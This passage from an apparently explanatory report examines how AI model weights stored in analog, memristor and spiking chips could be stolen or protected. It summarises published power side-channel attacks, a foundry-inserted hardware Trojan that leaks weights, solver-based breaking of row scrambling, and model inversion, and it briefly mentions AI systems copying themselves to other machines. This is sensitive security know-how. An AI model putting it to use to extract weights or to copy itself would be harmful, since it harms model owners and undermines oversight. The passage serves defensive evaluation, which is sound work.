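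IBM built these chips for research and didn't try to fit in as many weights as possible. Le Gallo and colleagues suggest placing the cells closer together or stacking them in layers. Büchel and colleagues regard stacked memory as suitable for models with billions or even trillions of weights. They cite an estimate, from a simulation of a chip nobody has built, that stacked memory could be up to a thousand times as energy-efficient as GPUs for mixture-of-experts models. Such models are divided into many blocks, and each token uses only a few, so most of the stored weights are idle at any moment. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) surveys simulations of actual language models, which had only 1 to 3 billion weights.

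For now, holding a frontier model in PCM is impractical, and the models that could realistically be held in analog memory are small ones for speech, images and sensors. Their theft would be a commercial loss for the owner but hardly a matter of national security. The security questions will become more serious if density improves several hundredfold, which is roughly what IBM's designs would need to match the HC1.

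### Analog chips on the market

Mythic, an American start-up, stores weights in flash cells, which, like PCM, keep their contents without power. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026) in *Mythic and Videantis* that the analog chip handles only matrix multiplication, about 95% of the work. Mythic has teamed up with Videantis, a designer of digital processors, for the other 5%. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists cars, robots, defence and company language models among its markets.

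EnCharge AI takes the other approach with its EN100 chip, which computes with capacitors and has 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory alongside. The company announced the chip in May 2025 and rates it at more than 200 TOPS for about 8 watts. Peddie (2026) reports in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* that, as of November 2026, the company had published no sales figures, price or benchmarks and had given no date for general availability. Peddie calculates that if the weights stream from the ordinary memory, a model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each could produce only about 10 tokens per second, because the chip would have to read all 7 gigabytes for every token.

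If the EN100 does work that way, it belongs with GPUs and IBM's NorthPole for security purposes, even though its arithmetic is analog. A buyer who wants to know what a discarded card might reveal should ask where it stores the weights, because the buyer can't tell this from the word "analog" alone.

### The file remains, in more than one version

Analog programming adds a noise-tolerant version of the originally trained model and a list of target conductances for each array. The computer that programs the chips must have at least the target conductances. In IBM's laboratory, a host computer connected by Ethernet ran the experiments on the 64-core chip. Such a machine needs as much protection as the server that holds the original model.

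A model adapted for analog hardware is also useful on ordinary digital chips. Büchel and colleagues rounded their noise-tolerant Phi-3-mini to 4 bits per weight for digital chips, and its average score was 66.6, slightly better than the 66.2 it achieved with simulated analog noise. Someone who stole the file could therefore run a model at least as good as the one in the chip without analog hardware.

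The owner has good reason to keep the file while the chips are in service, because chips fail and need replacing, and cells may drift too far for a shared correction to fix. The file also lets the owner repair a model that turns out to have a dangerous fault by writing a corrected version into the same chips, which Taalas's customers can't do. But if the chips are in cars or robots, the owner has to send the new weights to each device, and every delivery is another opportunity to steal them.

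Analog memory is clearly safer than hardwiring in one respect, because the companies that make the chip never need to see the model. An outside foundry made the transistors for IBM's chips, and IBM added the PCM cells at its own site in Albany, but neither step required knowing what model the chip would run. A developer could buy blank chips and program them in its own building, so no supplier would receive the weights.

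### A switched-off chip still contains the model

A PCM chip keeps its model when the power is off, as IBM Research notes. This lets the chip start work immediately, but it also means that every programmed chip needs protection from the time a model is written into it until the model is erased or the chip is destroyed. That includes chips in storage, in transit, under repair or awaiting disposal.

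Drift won't erase the model, so an owner who throws a chip away should assume that the model is still in it. ALBERT lost only about 5% of its accuracy in 30 days without correction, and because drift slows down, the next 5% should take much longer than another month. IBM's published measurements cover weeks, so they don't show whether a chip would still work well after ten years in storage. Heat may matter too, since temperature affects conductance.

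Companies already wipe or shred hard drives that hold weight files, and they would have to do the same with analog accelerators. An ordinary data centre may overlook this because it is used to reselling old processors. A working chip is simple to wipe, since writing a new model already begins by resetting every cell. At the pulse lengths Le Gallo and colleagues used, the reset pulses for one core would take about a millisecond in total. A chip that no longer responds to commands can't be wiped this way, so the owner has to destroy it.

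Mythic's markets make this harder. A car maker loses track of its chips when it sells the cars, and a military drone may come down in an adversary's territory with its model intact. For such products, it would be wise to store only weights whose loss the owner could tolerate, or to have the device erase itself when someone tampers with it.

### Could an analog chip act as a security module?

Analog memory is better suited than a GPU to the kind of sealed module RAND recommended, which is modelled on the devices banks use for secret keys. A GPU's connection to its memory constantly carries the weights, and whoever controls the machine can try to tap it. In the 64-core chip, the weights have to be loaded only once and then stay in place, while only the inputs and outputs of each layer travel.

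A manufacturer could therefore build the chip so that the loop of writing and checking runs entirely inside it and no command reports a cell's value to the outside. The developer would program the chips in a guarded room and then permanently disable the programming circuits, for instance by burning out a fuse on each chip. An intruder who later took over the server could use the model but would have no file of weights to copy and no instruction that returned them. Unlike a GPU with confidential computing, the chip would not need encrypted memory, because the weights would never leave it.

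This plan is difficult because analog memory has to be read. The chip checks a cell up to 30 times while writing it. Cells also have to be read to find faulty ones at the factory, investigate chips that perform badly, and measure drift before correcting it. Stored values can also be estimated without a dedicated read command. In a routine check of how accurately they had written the weights, Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 known inputs to each core and estimated the stored values from the outputs. A chip that outputs the exact results of every core therefore also reveals a good deal about its weights.

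The idea can still work because these tasks need very different amounts of information. The simplest drift correction uses one number per core, which reveals little about the core's 65,536 separate weights. Writing requires exact readings of single cells, but only a comparison circuit beside the array needs to receive them. The factory can test a chip with random values before any secret model is loaded. Fault-finding would suffer most, because an engineer who can't look inside a failed chip may never learn why it failed. Blowing a fuse would also prevent the owner from correcting the model later. A less restrictive rule would let the owner reopen the programming circuits only after the chip has erased every cell.

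The first of two further problems that are harder to solve is the number of chips. A sealed chip can hide its intermediate results if it contains the whole model, but a model spread over 449 chips has to send those results from one chip to the next. The maker would then have to encrypt the connections or seal the entire cabinet, which would remove much of the simplicity that made the idea attractive. Even for small models, IBM's demonstrations passed intermediate results through external hardware.

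The second is physical attack, which researchers have tried on related chips. A conventional security module can keep its key in memory that needs power to hold data, so cutting the power erases the key. A PCM chip retains its data without power, so a module containing one would need its own energy reserve to erase the chip, and a sensor that detects the intrusion early enough to do so.

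## Chips that learn in place, and Hinton's mortal computation

Every chip described so far gets its weights from a file, and someone has to guard that file however well the chip protects its contents. A chip that learned for itself might not need such a file. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce today's standard training method, explored this possibility in a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. He wanted to make computers cheaper and less power-hungry rather than more secure, but if learned weights work in only one device, it seems to follow that nobody can steal a usable copy of them.

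### Why the knowledge would die with the hardware

Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that the separation is worthwhile when people have to tell a computer exactly what to do, but that a machine that learns what to do could manage without it. It could use low-power analog parts, each slightly different, and learn weights that suit its own parts.

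Those weights would be wrong for any other machine. Suppose a task needs 5 units of current from a cell that passes only 80% of what its setting calls for. Learning raises the setting to 6.25, which gives the right current. If that setting is copied to a second chip, where the corresponding cell passes 110%, the cell gives 6.875 units, which is 37.5% too much. The uncorrected setting of 5 would have given 5.5 units, only 10% too much, so the correction learned on the first chip increases the error on the second.

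Hinton calls such a computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (Hinton 2022, quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). A newer device can acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate the older one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. A digital model survives the loss of any machine as long as someone has stored its weights.

### Training without an exact model of the chip

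The standard training method, backpropagation, runs an example forward through the network, measures the error in the output, and then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to it. The calculation depends on how strongly each layer responds to a small change in its input. On a GPU, the software can compute this response exactly because it specifies the arithmetic. On an analog chip, it needs a model of the hardware. If the model overstates the response of each of ten layers by 10%, the corrections to weights at the input end are about 2.6 times as large as they should be. If the model's errors vary from cell to cell, some corrections may even change a weight in the wrong direction.

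A chip can run the backward pass through its own arrays, but this requires extra circuits to send signals in reverse and memory to store every layer's intermediate results. The forward-forward procedure avoids both by using two forward passes. One pass uses a correct pairing, such as a photograph of a polar bear with the label "polar bear", and the other uses a false one, such as the same photograph with the label "giant panda".

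Each layer computes its own "goodness", the sum of the squares of its neurons' outputs. If three neurons output 3, 1 and 2, the goodness is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The layer adjusts its weights to raise this number for correct pairings and lower it for false ones. It can do this using only its own inputs and outputs, without knowing how the hardware in other layers behaves.

*Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), covers networks that compute with adjustable physical systems, including optical, acoustic and analog electronic ones. Physics-aware training is a compromise in which the real device performs the forward pass and an approximate digital model performs the backward pass. The model only has to get the direction of the corrections roughly right. Wright, Onodera and colleagues used this method to train an optical, a mechanical and an electrical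 system in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021). Researchers can also train without a model by changing each weight slightly and measuring the result, but the number of trials grows with the number of weights.

### What chips have learned so far

The largest forward-forward experiment on memristors used at most 8,064 of these memory cells, whose resistance can be set and persists without power. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained their arrays to distinguish four kinds of bear (brown bears, sloth bears, polar bears and giant pandas). A network already trained in the usual way and running in software first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, so the memristors learned only the final classification.

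Each of these memristors contains a thin conducting filament. A pulse of less than one volt dissolves a little of the filament and lowers the cell's conductance. The pulses can't raise it again, but here too each weight is the difference between two cells. To raise a weight of 20, stored as 60 and 40, the chip sends a pulse to the second cell, which might drop to 39 and make the weight 21. The chip doesn't check how far the conductance dropped. Learning requires most changes to be in the right direction, and later pulses make up for uneven steps.

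With two layers, forward-forward training reached an average accuracy of 89.5% over five runs, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same cells and about 93.8% in ordinary software. In the runs on physical cells, the cells stored and updated the weights, while a computer read the weights and did the multiplication. In another test, a smaller array did the multiplication for a single layer, while software still calculated the corrections. Accuracy there averaged 69.5% and ranged from 65.3% to 76.7%.

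Renaudineau and colleagues also found that a network trained with a single-pass variant of forward-forward lost no accuracy over two months. The longest previous test of retention after on-chip learning lasted 60 hours. Most earlier experiments trained only one layer or ran the backward pass in software. One ran it in hardware, using six devices, on a logic problem with four possible inputs.

Spiking chips can learn too. In *CLANE*, Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026) used Intel's Loihi 2 to recognise human actions recorded by a camera that reports only changes in brightness. They used a GPU to train the main network on 38 kinds of action, then froze it and loaded it onto the chip. The chip then learned 12 new actions from ten examples each. Whenever it was shown a new action or made a mistake, it stored a summary of the recording as a prototype to compare with later recordings.

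Loihi 2 ended with 70.4% accuracy on the new actions. A similar system on a small Nvidia GPU reached 73.0% but used over 100 times as much energy. Another GPU design, which does not process recordings as they arrive, reached 74.9% and used about half as much energy as Loihi 2.

Some device research is moving away from the irregular parts that Hinton had in mind. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) simulates cells that step evenly up and down through 16,384 distinct levels. A simulated grid of 64 by 10 weights learned to read handwritten digits, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, with 95.31% accuracy, close to the 96.1% that ordinary software achieved. Weights will be easier to move from one chip to another as such cells become more uniform.

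### How closely the weights belong to one chip

Optical chips provide the best evidence for Hinton's claim, although the comparisons between chips are simulations. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) simulates chips reading handwritten digits. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (Bashir, Behera and colleagues, 2026) simulates chips detecting forged banknotes, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. Both groups moved settings learned on one chip to others of the same design.

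| Simulated task | Trained on one chip, used there | Trained on one chip, used on others | Trained to tolerate variation, used on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Xu and colleagues) | 92.3% | 58.6% | 95.2% |
| Banknotes (Bashir and colleagues) | at least 99.9% | 67.9% | 93.7% |

Bashir and colleagues also derived what fitting to one chip costs on the others. Let E be the average squared error when real chips use settings meant for a perfect chip, and let f be the share of that error that fitting can remove. For small manufacturing differences,

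error on the chip's own task = (1 − f) × E

error on other chips = (1 + f) × E

If fitting removes all of the error (f = 1), the same settings give an error of 2E on another chip, because that chip has its own faults and also receives a correction for faults it doesn't have. In the simulations, this prediction was close for moderate differences and overstated the gap for large ones.

The table shows the worst cases, where chips differ the most in each group's tests. At the two lowest levels of difference that Bashir and colleagues tried on the banknote task, even settings fitted to one chip were more than 99.5% accurate on others. Owners can also train settings to work across chips, as the last column shows. Xu and colleagues look for settings at which small changes barely affect the result, and Bashir and colleagues average the error over many simulated chips.

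Memristors fit the idea of mortal weights less well. Manufacturing faults in the optical chips change what a given setting does, whereas in the bear classifier they mainly change how far each pulse moves a cell. Once training ends, someone can measure the cell's conductance and write it into another cell. Renaudineau and colleagues did nearly this to compare durability. They rounded one network's learned weights to six levels and wrote them into memristors by the conventional method. This version was 90.07% accurate, against 90.62% for the unrounded weights in software, but it was less durable, losing nearly three percentage points of accuracy in 25 hours of constant reading.

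*Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the opposite of what Hinton's argument implies. In its simulations, networks trained with the hardware's imperfections kept their accuracy on a new chip, while networks trained in ordinary software lost much of theirs. Training on imperfect hardware can produce weights that depend on one chip's particular imperfections or weights that tolerate imperfections in general, and an owner can find out which only by testing them on a second chip.

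### Can anyone steal what they can't copy?

A thief can take the device and use it without extracting anything, as with a hardwired chip. But the owner of a mortal device then has no model left, so the theft is also sabotage. The thief may need to recreate the device's working conditions. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a real optical chip with conventionally trained settings fell from 80% accuracy to 7% as its temperature varied between 21 and 23 °C. A thief can solve this problem with a temperature controller.

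Measuring the cells is harder, because someone copying the chip may need to know how each cell behaves as well as how it is set. Kleiner notes that mortal computation could mean an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows. If so, someone who took enough measurements could copy it. Kleiner also considers a stronger reading, in which the device does something an ordinary computer can't, but no chip built so far supports that reading.

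The owner may already have measured the chip. Xu and colleagues tested a method that learns a digital model of the individual device during training, which raised accuracy from 67.7% to 92.3% in simulation. An owner who trains this way has a file with the settings and a description of the hardware they were made for. Physics-aware training also needs a computer that keeps track of the settings. In Renaudineau and colleagues' two-layer experiments, a computer read every cell at each step of training. Anyone who claims that a model exists only in its chip should therefore be able to show what the training computer kept.

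Loihi 2 learns in place but isn't mortal in Hinton's sense. It is digital, and its built-in processors can read the learned weights, so an owner could save them exactly.

Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, complain that device studies often report variation without specifying what an attacker knows, can access or wants. The attacker's goal matters because differences between cells protect some things better than others. Engineers use these differences to make physical unclonable functions, circuits that respond to test signals in a way unique to each chip. An attacker has to match that response closely to forge it, whereas a copied model only needs to work about as well as the original. The bear classifier, for example, still worked after its weights were reduced to six levels.

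Imitation is the hardest kind of copying to rule out, because Hinton's argument relies on it. If a younger device can learn from an older one's outputs, so can a competitor's model, and that model can be an ordinary digital network whose weights the competitor can copy freely. Companies already have disputes over this practice, called distillation, with digital models. The owner of a mortal device can protect against it only by letting few people use the device or by limiting how many questions it answers.

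The claim does hold against someone who breaks into a server over the network, if training left no file of the weights and the chip has no command for reading its cells. But the sealed analog module discussed earlier would offer the same protection, and its owner could still keep a master copy locked away elsewhere.

### What the owner gives up

Without a copy of the weights, a fire or an electrical fault could destroy the model permanently. The owner could keep the training data and train a replacement, but it would have different weights and might behave differently. The owner also could not restore an earlier version if the chip learned something harmful.

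A manufacturer with ten thousand such devices would have ten thousand different models, so a safety test on one device would provide little evidence about the others. Kashif and colleagues add that auditors would struggle to freeze or reproduce a network that is still learning.

Each unit would also need its own training, which *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) calls impractical for millions of devices. Lower-energy training would help, and Momeni and colleagues report that some physical methods could use 10,000 times less energy than GPUs. At that ratio, training 10,000 units would take as much energy as training one model on GPUs, and training ten million phones would take a thousand times as much. The manufacturer wouldn't have to find new learning settings for each chip, however. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), settings tuned on any one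 of three chips worked on the other two, although every chip still had to learn its game from scratch.

Hinton emphasizes the loss of pooled learning most. Thousands of copies of a digital model can study different data and then average their weight changes. If three copies want to change the same weight by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, all three change it by +0.1, and each benefits from what the others saw. This works because the weight does the same job in every copy. It does different jobs in devices that have each adapted to their own faults, so the average may suit none of them.

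In a 2026 interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a digital model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. Teaching through text is far slower. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, so a trillion bits would take about 60 billion tokens. At 17,000 tokens per second, Taalas's HC1 would need 40 days to write them. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls digital models "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information.

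Hinton has also seen a safety benefit in this loss. In a *Wired* interview, part of which appears on Dropmark, he suggested that analog AI would be less dangerous because separate systems couldn't easily merge what they had learned. It would also be harder for them to copy themselves onto other machines. But a developer who chose such hardware for safety would give up the easy sharing of knowledge that, in Hinton's view, lets digital models learn so much more than people, and competitors would have little reason to do the same.

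### How far this is from a frontier model

The bear classifier's 8,064 memristors hold at most 4,032 weights, because each weight takes two memristors. Llama 3.1 8B has about two million times as many weights, and a trillion-weight model has about 250 million times as many. IBM's 64-core chip can hold a thousand times as many weights as the bear classifier, but IBM writes those weights from a file. Momeni and colleagues mention an optical network with 10,000 trained parameters, and in 2024 they described the whole field as "small-scale laboratory demonstrations".

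Training, like size, is an obstacle. Momeni and colleagues found no alternative training method that had matched backpropagation at scale, and Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that general intelligence may nevertheless require computation that is inseparable from its hardware. The 2026 results improve durability and energy use but don't bring a language model that learns in place any closer to practical use.

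Small additions to ordinary models are much more realistic. For both the bear classifier and the Loihi system, developers trained a large network in the usual way and then froze it, and only a small final part learns on the chip. Renaudineau and colleagues suggest hardwiring the frozen part, and they analyse a heart monitor whose classifier could adapt in place. The monitor's maker would still have the main network in a file, with all the usual reasons to guard it. What the monitor had learned from its wearer would exist only in the device, so losing the device would mean losing that adaptation and perhaps exposing some of the wearer's medical data.

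## Published experiments on extracting models from these chips

A chip with no command for reading its weights can still reveal something about them, because its power use depends partly on the numbers it computes with. Researchers at several universities have studied how much someone could learn about a model by measuring in-memory and spiking chips. Their results matter for the sealed analog module discussed earlier and for anyone who plans to sell chips containing a secret model.

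How much an attacker can learn about a model depends on their access to the chip. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) sorts access to a memristor chip into three levels. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture, chooses its inputs and can read the conductance of every memristor, which exposes the weights. Grey-box access covers everything in between. Most of the experiments assume some form of grey-box access, in which the attacker has the chip on a bench, sends it chosen inputs and measures its power use.

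The buyer of a device can do this, and so can an army that captures one, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can't. Lillis and colleagues, who write about chips for analysing radio signals, mention an American drone that Iran reportedly captured by jamming its sensors and feeding it false GPS coordinates.

### The layers of a network, without its weights

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, simulated an analog chip with resistive memory, a kind of memristor. The chip held a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, with about 62,000 weights spread over 23 arrays. The simulated attacker knows the chip's design but nothing about the network, controls the inputs, and can measure each array's power use. The attacker can't reach individual cells.

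They deduced from the simulated power traces that the network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every input contributes to every output. They also recovered the size of each layer, and the result matched the original, but they didn't recover any weights.

The leak is a side effect of in-memory computing. A GPU runs all of a network's layers through the same circuits, whereas an in-memory chip gives each layer its own arrays, which start and finish at their own times. This keeps the weights in place but makes the layers easier to tell apart.

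A thief who knows only the layers would still have to train the model. Many commercial services use well-known architectures, so their owners would lose little, but a developer with an unusual architecture would lose a trade secret.

The method also needed good measurements. Wang and colleagues tested the step that estimates layer sizes under 16 combinations of electrical noise and sampling rate. The step succeeded in 6, failed for the fully connected layers in 5, and failed more broadly in the other 5. They argue that off-the-shelf equipment is good enough, but they didn't test this on a chip.

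The paper proposes defences that make the arrays look alike. The chip could run unused arrays as decoys, pad short tasks so that all arrays take equally long, or balance the power that different arrays use. Padding and decoys take extra time and energy, and the paper doesn't calculate how much.

The evidence for this kind of leak is stronger in conventional hardware. The survey of neuromorphic security by Sorrentino and colleagues describes MERCURY, an attack on an Nvidia accelerator design running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The attack's developers recovered the network's architecture from measured voltage fluctuations, with an error rate below 1%. They did this remotely, so an attacker doesn't always need physical access to the chip.

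### Exact weights from a digital circuit

*Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered every weight exactly from a simulated small digital in-memory computing circuit. The circuit stores 4-bit weights in SRAM and adds up the products with ordinary logic gates. The attacker can choose inputs and measure the circuit's power use, and knows how the circuit works but not which network it runs.

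A weight with more 1s in its binary form makes more gates switch, so the circuit's power use leaks information about its weights. Six of the 16 possible values contain exactly two 1s, so the number of 1s alone doesn't always identify a weight, but Mir and colleagues could tell those six apart too.

The 100% score on this test is weaker evidence about real chips than it seems, because the simulation had no noise and covered one small circuit, not a complete chip with other parts drawing power at the same time. Mir and colleagues expect the attack to work despite noise because the patterns were so distinct. They may well be right, but they didn't test the attack with noise.

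One suggested defence is masking, which uses a random number to split each weight into two parts. A weight of 5 might become 12 in one column and −7 in another. For an input of 2, the columns give 24 and −14, which add up to 10, or 2 × 5. If the random number keeps changing, an attacker who measures only one column's power use learns little about the 5. Changing the number means rewriting the cells, which is easy in SRAM but would wear out phase-change memory.

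The idea comes from *MaskedNet* (2019), which showed that power analysis could extract the secret weights of an unprotected conventional accelerator, then presented a protected design.

*Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, a 2026 paper from Mir's group, evaluates two other defences, again in simulation. According to figures from Sorrentino and colleagues, one adds 44% to the circuit's area and about 90% to its energy use. The other adds 214% to the area and 356% to the energy use. Saving energy is the main reason to compute in memory, so a maker of battery-powered devices would probably reject the second defence.

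Other researchers are looking for better balanced circuits. *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* examines chips for binary networks, whose weights take only two values. Its best designs even out the number of 1s the circuit handles and duplicate some parts to equalise power. These designs outperformed dual-rail logic, an older technique that pairs every signal with its opposite.

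### Weights from analog arrays

Analog arithmetic may not make a chip safer, because the chip usually has to convert each result into a digital number before the next layer can use it, and the converters switch a great deal. The arithmetic itself involves almost no switching, since it only adds currents on a wire.

In *TraceFormer*, Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues trained a neural network to infer a converter's output from its power use, and proposed a way to work out individual weights from that output. They assumed that the attacker fully controls the array's inputs and can measure the converter's power separately. They reported high accuracy in tests on real hardware that imitated the converters. Because this hardware was not an analog memory chip, the result is stronger evidence that converters leak information than that someone could extract a whole model this way.

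At least two groups had specifically targeted the weight values in an analog array before the 2025 paper by Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, who believe they were the first to do so. Read and colleagues, in 2022 work cited by Mir and colleagues, reported recovering weights from non-volatile memory with 99% accuracy by analysing light that the circuits give off as they run. That method is partly invasive, so it requires more than a connection to the chip's power supply. The other group recovered weights with the help of a saboteur in the supply chain.

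Roy and Shanbhag (2024) came closer to a real product, studying leaks from in-memory computing with magnetic memory on a prototype as well as in simulation. Sorrentino and colleagues say the costs and limitations of that work are only partly characterised.

### A malicious circuit added in manufacture

Makers of blank analog chips never need to see the model, but Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues showed in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (2023) that this protection depends on the makers being honest. A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone secretly adds to a chip during design or manufacture. Theirs stays inactive until the chip receives a particular input, then lets an attacker link the chip's power use to individual weights. The model could therefore be stolen later even if the owner programmed the chip in a guarded room.

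This attack assumes more access than any of the others. Someone has to tamper with the design or work at the foundry, and someone, possibly the same person, needs a finished chip, the secret input, equipment to measure power, and knowledge of the network's layers. An ordinary thief is unlikely to manage this, but a government with influence over a foundry might. In RAND's terms, the attack combines a supplier compromise with a side channel.

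Wu and colleagues ran the whole experiment in simulation. Their network had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with 41,000 weights in total, and recognised handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. They tested four kinds of memory and converters with 8 to 256 steps.

Wu and colleagues report recovering over 90% of the weights, except from ferroelectric memory with a coarse converter, where they recovered 64.1%. That share rose to 97.1% when the converter had four times as many steps. The recovered weights are approximate, because the converter sorts currents into steps and can't distinguish two weights whose currents fall into the same step. Very small weights produced too little current to register, so the team assigned them the lowest possible value.

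The copies still worked well. With a 32-step converter, the worst copy's accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's. Some copies were more accurate than the original, and Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the original's training had ended at a slightly poor solution.

Defending against a Trojan is difficult because a saboteur can add it after the designers have checked their work. One published detection tool checks an early description of the chip for wires that are almost never used, so it would miss a change made later in the layout. Masking the layout would add about 10% to power use and area. A converter with only four or eight steps would hide most of the weights, but would severely limit the networks the chip could run. Wu and colleagues couldn't test their circuit against existing detection tools because the tools weren't openly available, so their claim that it would escape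 notice is based partly on argument rather than testing.

At least one Trojan for spiking networks has run on real hardware. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a design by Raptis and colleagues (2025) that used 0.138% of an FPGA's logic blocks and 0.028% of its power, which suggests that a malicious circuit may need very little room. The Trojan disrupts the network by driving neurons to their maximum activity, but it doesn't reveal weights.

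A developer that buys blank chips therefore has to trust the foundry not to tamper with them. Opening and inspecting a sample of each delivery would be a sensible precaution for a valuable model.

### Scrambled rows, marked columns and encryption

An owner can try to make the weights useless to anyone who reads the cells. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, propose a circuit that uses a secret key to decide which input goes to which row. Suppose the inputs are 2, 5 and 1 and their weights are 3, 1 and 4. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. If the array stores the weights in the order 4, 3, 1, a thief who uses them in that order without the key gets 8 + 15 + 1 = 24.

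Rahman and Burleson also add two watermark columns. These contain a fixed pattern instead of weights and produce a recognisable current, so an owner can prove where an array came from. The watermarks don't stop anyone from extracting the weights, and they help in a dispute only if the pattern is still there to check.

In simulations of an array of 256 by 128 cells, the additions increased power use by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%, far less than the defences for digital circuits. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Rahman and Burleson filled their array with invented weights and measured only the protection's overhead, without testing it against an attack. Their figure of about 2<sup>109</sup> possible keys shows only how hard the key would be to guess.

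*CiMSAT* (2024), which Sorrentino and colleagues summarise, treats a scrambled in-memory chip as a logical puzzle and uses software to solve for the key, which is much faster than guessing. In tests on 176 configurations of 14 defences, it undid 90% of the configurations within 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) and 98% within roughly a day. The unscrambled models regained high accuracy on two standard image datasets. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that a fixed key is not enough protection by itself.

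Rahman and Burleson recommend changing the key periodically. The owner would have to rewrite the weights in a new order each time, which requires a secure connection to every chip and wears out the cells. They didn't test whether this would defeat an attack like *CiMSAT*.

Encryption is a more familiar way to protect stored weights, and it would help if a chip is lost or thrown away while switched off. It helps less while the chip is running because, as Wu and colleagues point out, at least one layer has to be unencrypted at any moment for the chip to compute. Repeatedly decrypting and re-encrypting the weights also shortens the memristors' lives. Sorrentino and colleagues describe SNNGX (Wong and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for spiking networks that avoids part of this wear by never writing the decrypted weights back into memory.

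### Recovering what a model has seen

Some attacks target the training data instead of the weights. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker already has the trained weights and knows the architecture. The attacker then uses model inversion, which is a search for an input that the model would treat as typical of a category. If each category is a person's face, that input may show roughly what the person looks like, though the method doesn't retrieve any particular training example.

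The tests ran small networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, faces and recorded gestures, all in simulation. Moving the digit classifier from ordinary software to simulated memristors lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.9%. For one digit, the similarity of the reconstructed image to a real one fell from 0.368 to 0.360, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Larger hardware faults did matter, but not in a consistent direction. These are the averages for handwritten digits:

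| Simulated condition | Accuracy of the classifier | Similarity of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal memristor chip | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Drift | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Noise in the weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Neurons' firing threshold shifted | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Some spikes missing | 70.2% | 0.328 |

The faults in the last two rows reduce accuracy equally, but one makes the reconstruction much better and the other leaves it unchanged. An owner therefore can't judge from a faulty chip's performance how much it reveals. Sorrentino and colleagues suggest that designers could add noise to the weights to protect privacy. At the level they simulated, this lowered similarity by 36% but also reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points, which few users would accept.

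*PowerGAN* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructs users' private inputs from the power use of an analog in-memory chip. It assumes that the attacker knows the hardware's design. In simulation, the attack recovered MRI scans even with 20% noise in the power readings. A hospital that chose such a chip to keep scans off the internet would still have to control who could get near the machine.

### Does noise protect the weights?

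Whether an analog chip's imprecision makes its contents harder to steal depends on where the imprecision comes from. Random measurement errors shrink with repetition, so the average of 100 readings has about a tenth of the random error of a single one. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the step that estimates the size of a convolutional layer's pattern detectors tolerated noise well, probably because those layers repeat their work many times in each run.

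Averaging doesn't remove the differences between cells, but these differences don't hide the weights. If a cell ended up 5% too high when the owner programmed it, a good measurement gives that higher value, which is also the value the chip computes with. The thief gets the model as that chip holds it, which may be slightly worse than the master copy but is good enough for the chip's owner to use.

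Wu and colleagues simulated differences between cells and variations in temperature and voltage, and still recovered most of the weights. The converter's coarse resolution limited them more than these variations did. The copied weights were imprecise, but the copies were nearly as accurate as the original model. Noise-tolerant training may even help a thief, since a model that works despite errors in its own chip should also work despite similar errors in a copy.

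This doesn't hold equally for every model. Simulated noise clearly weakened the language model Phi-3-mini before IBM retrained it, so a noisy copy of a model without such retraining could be noticeably worse. Noise can also stop an attack when the signal is weak and the equipment poor, as it did in some of Wang and colleagues' tests. But mostly it makes extraction slower and the copy less exact, and it isn't a reliable way to keep a model secret.

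### How far the evidence reaches

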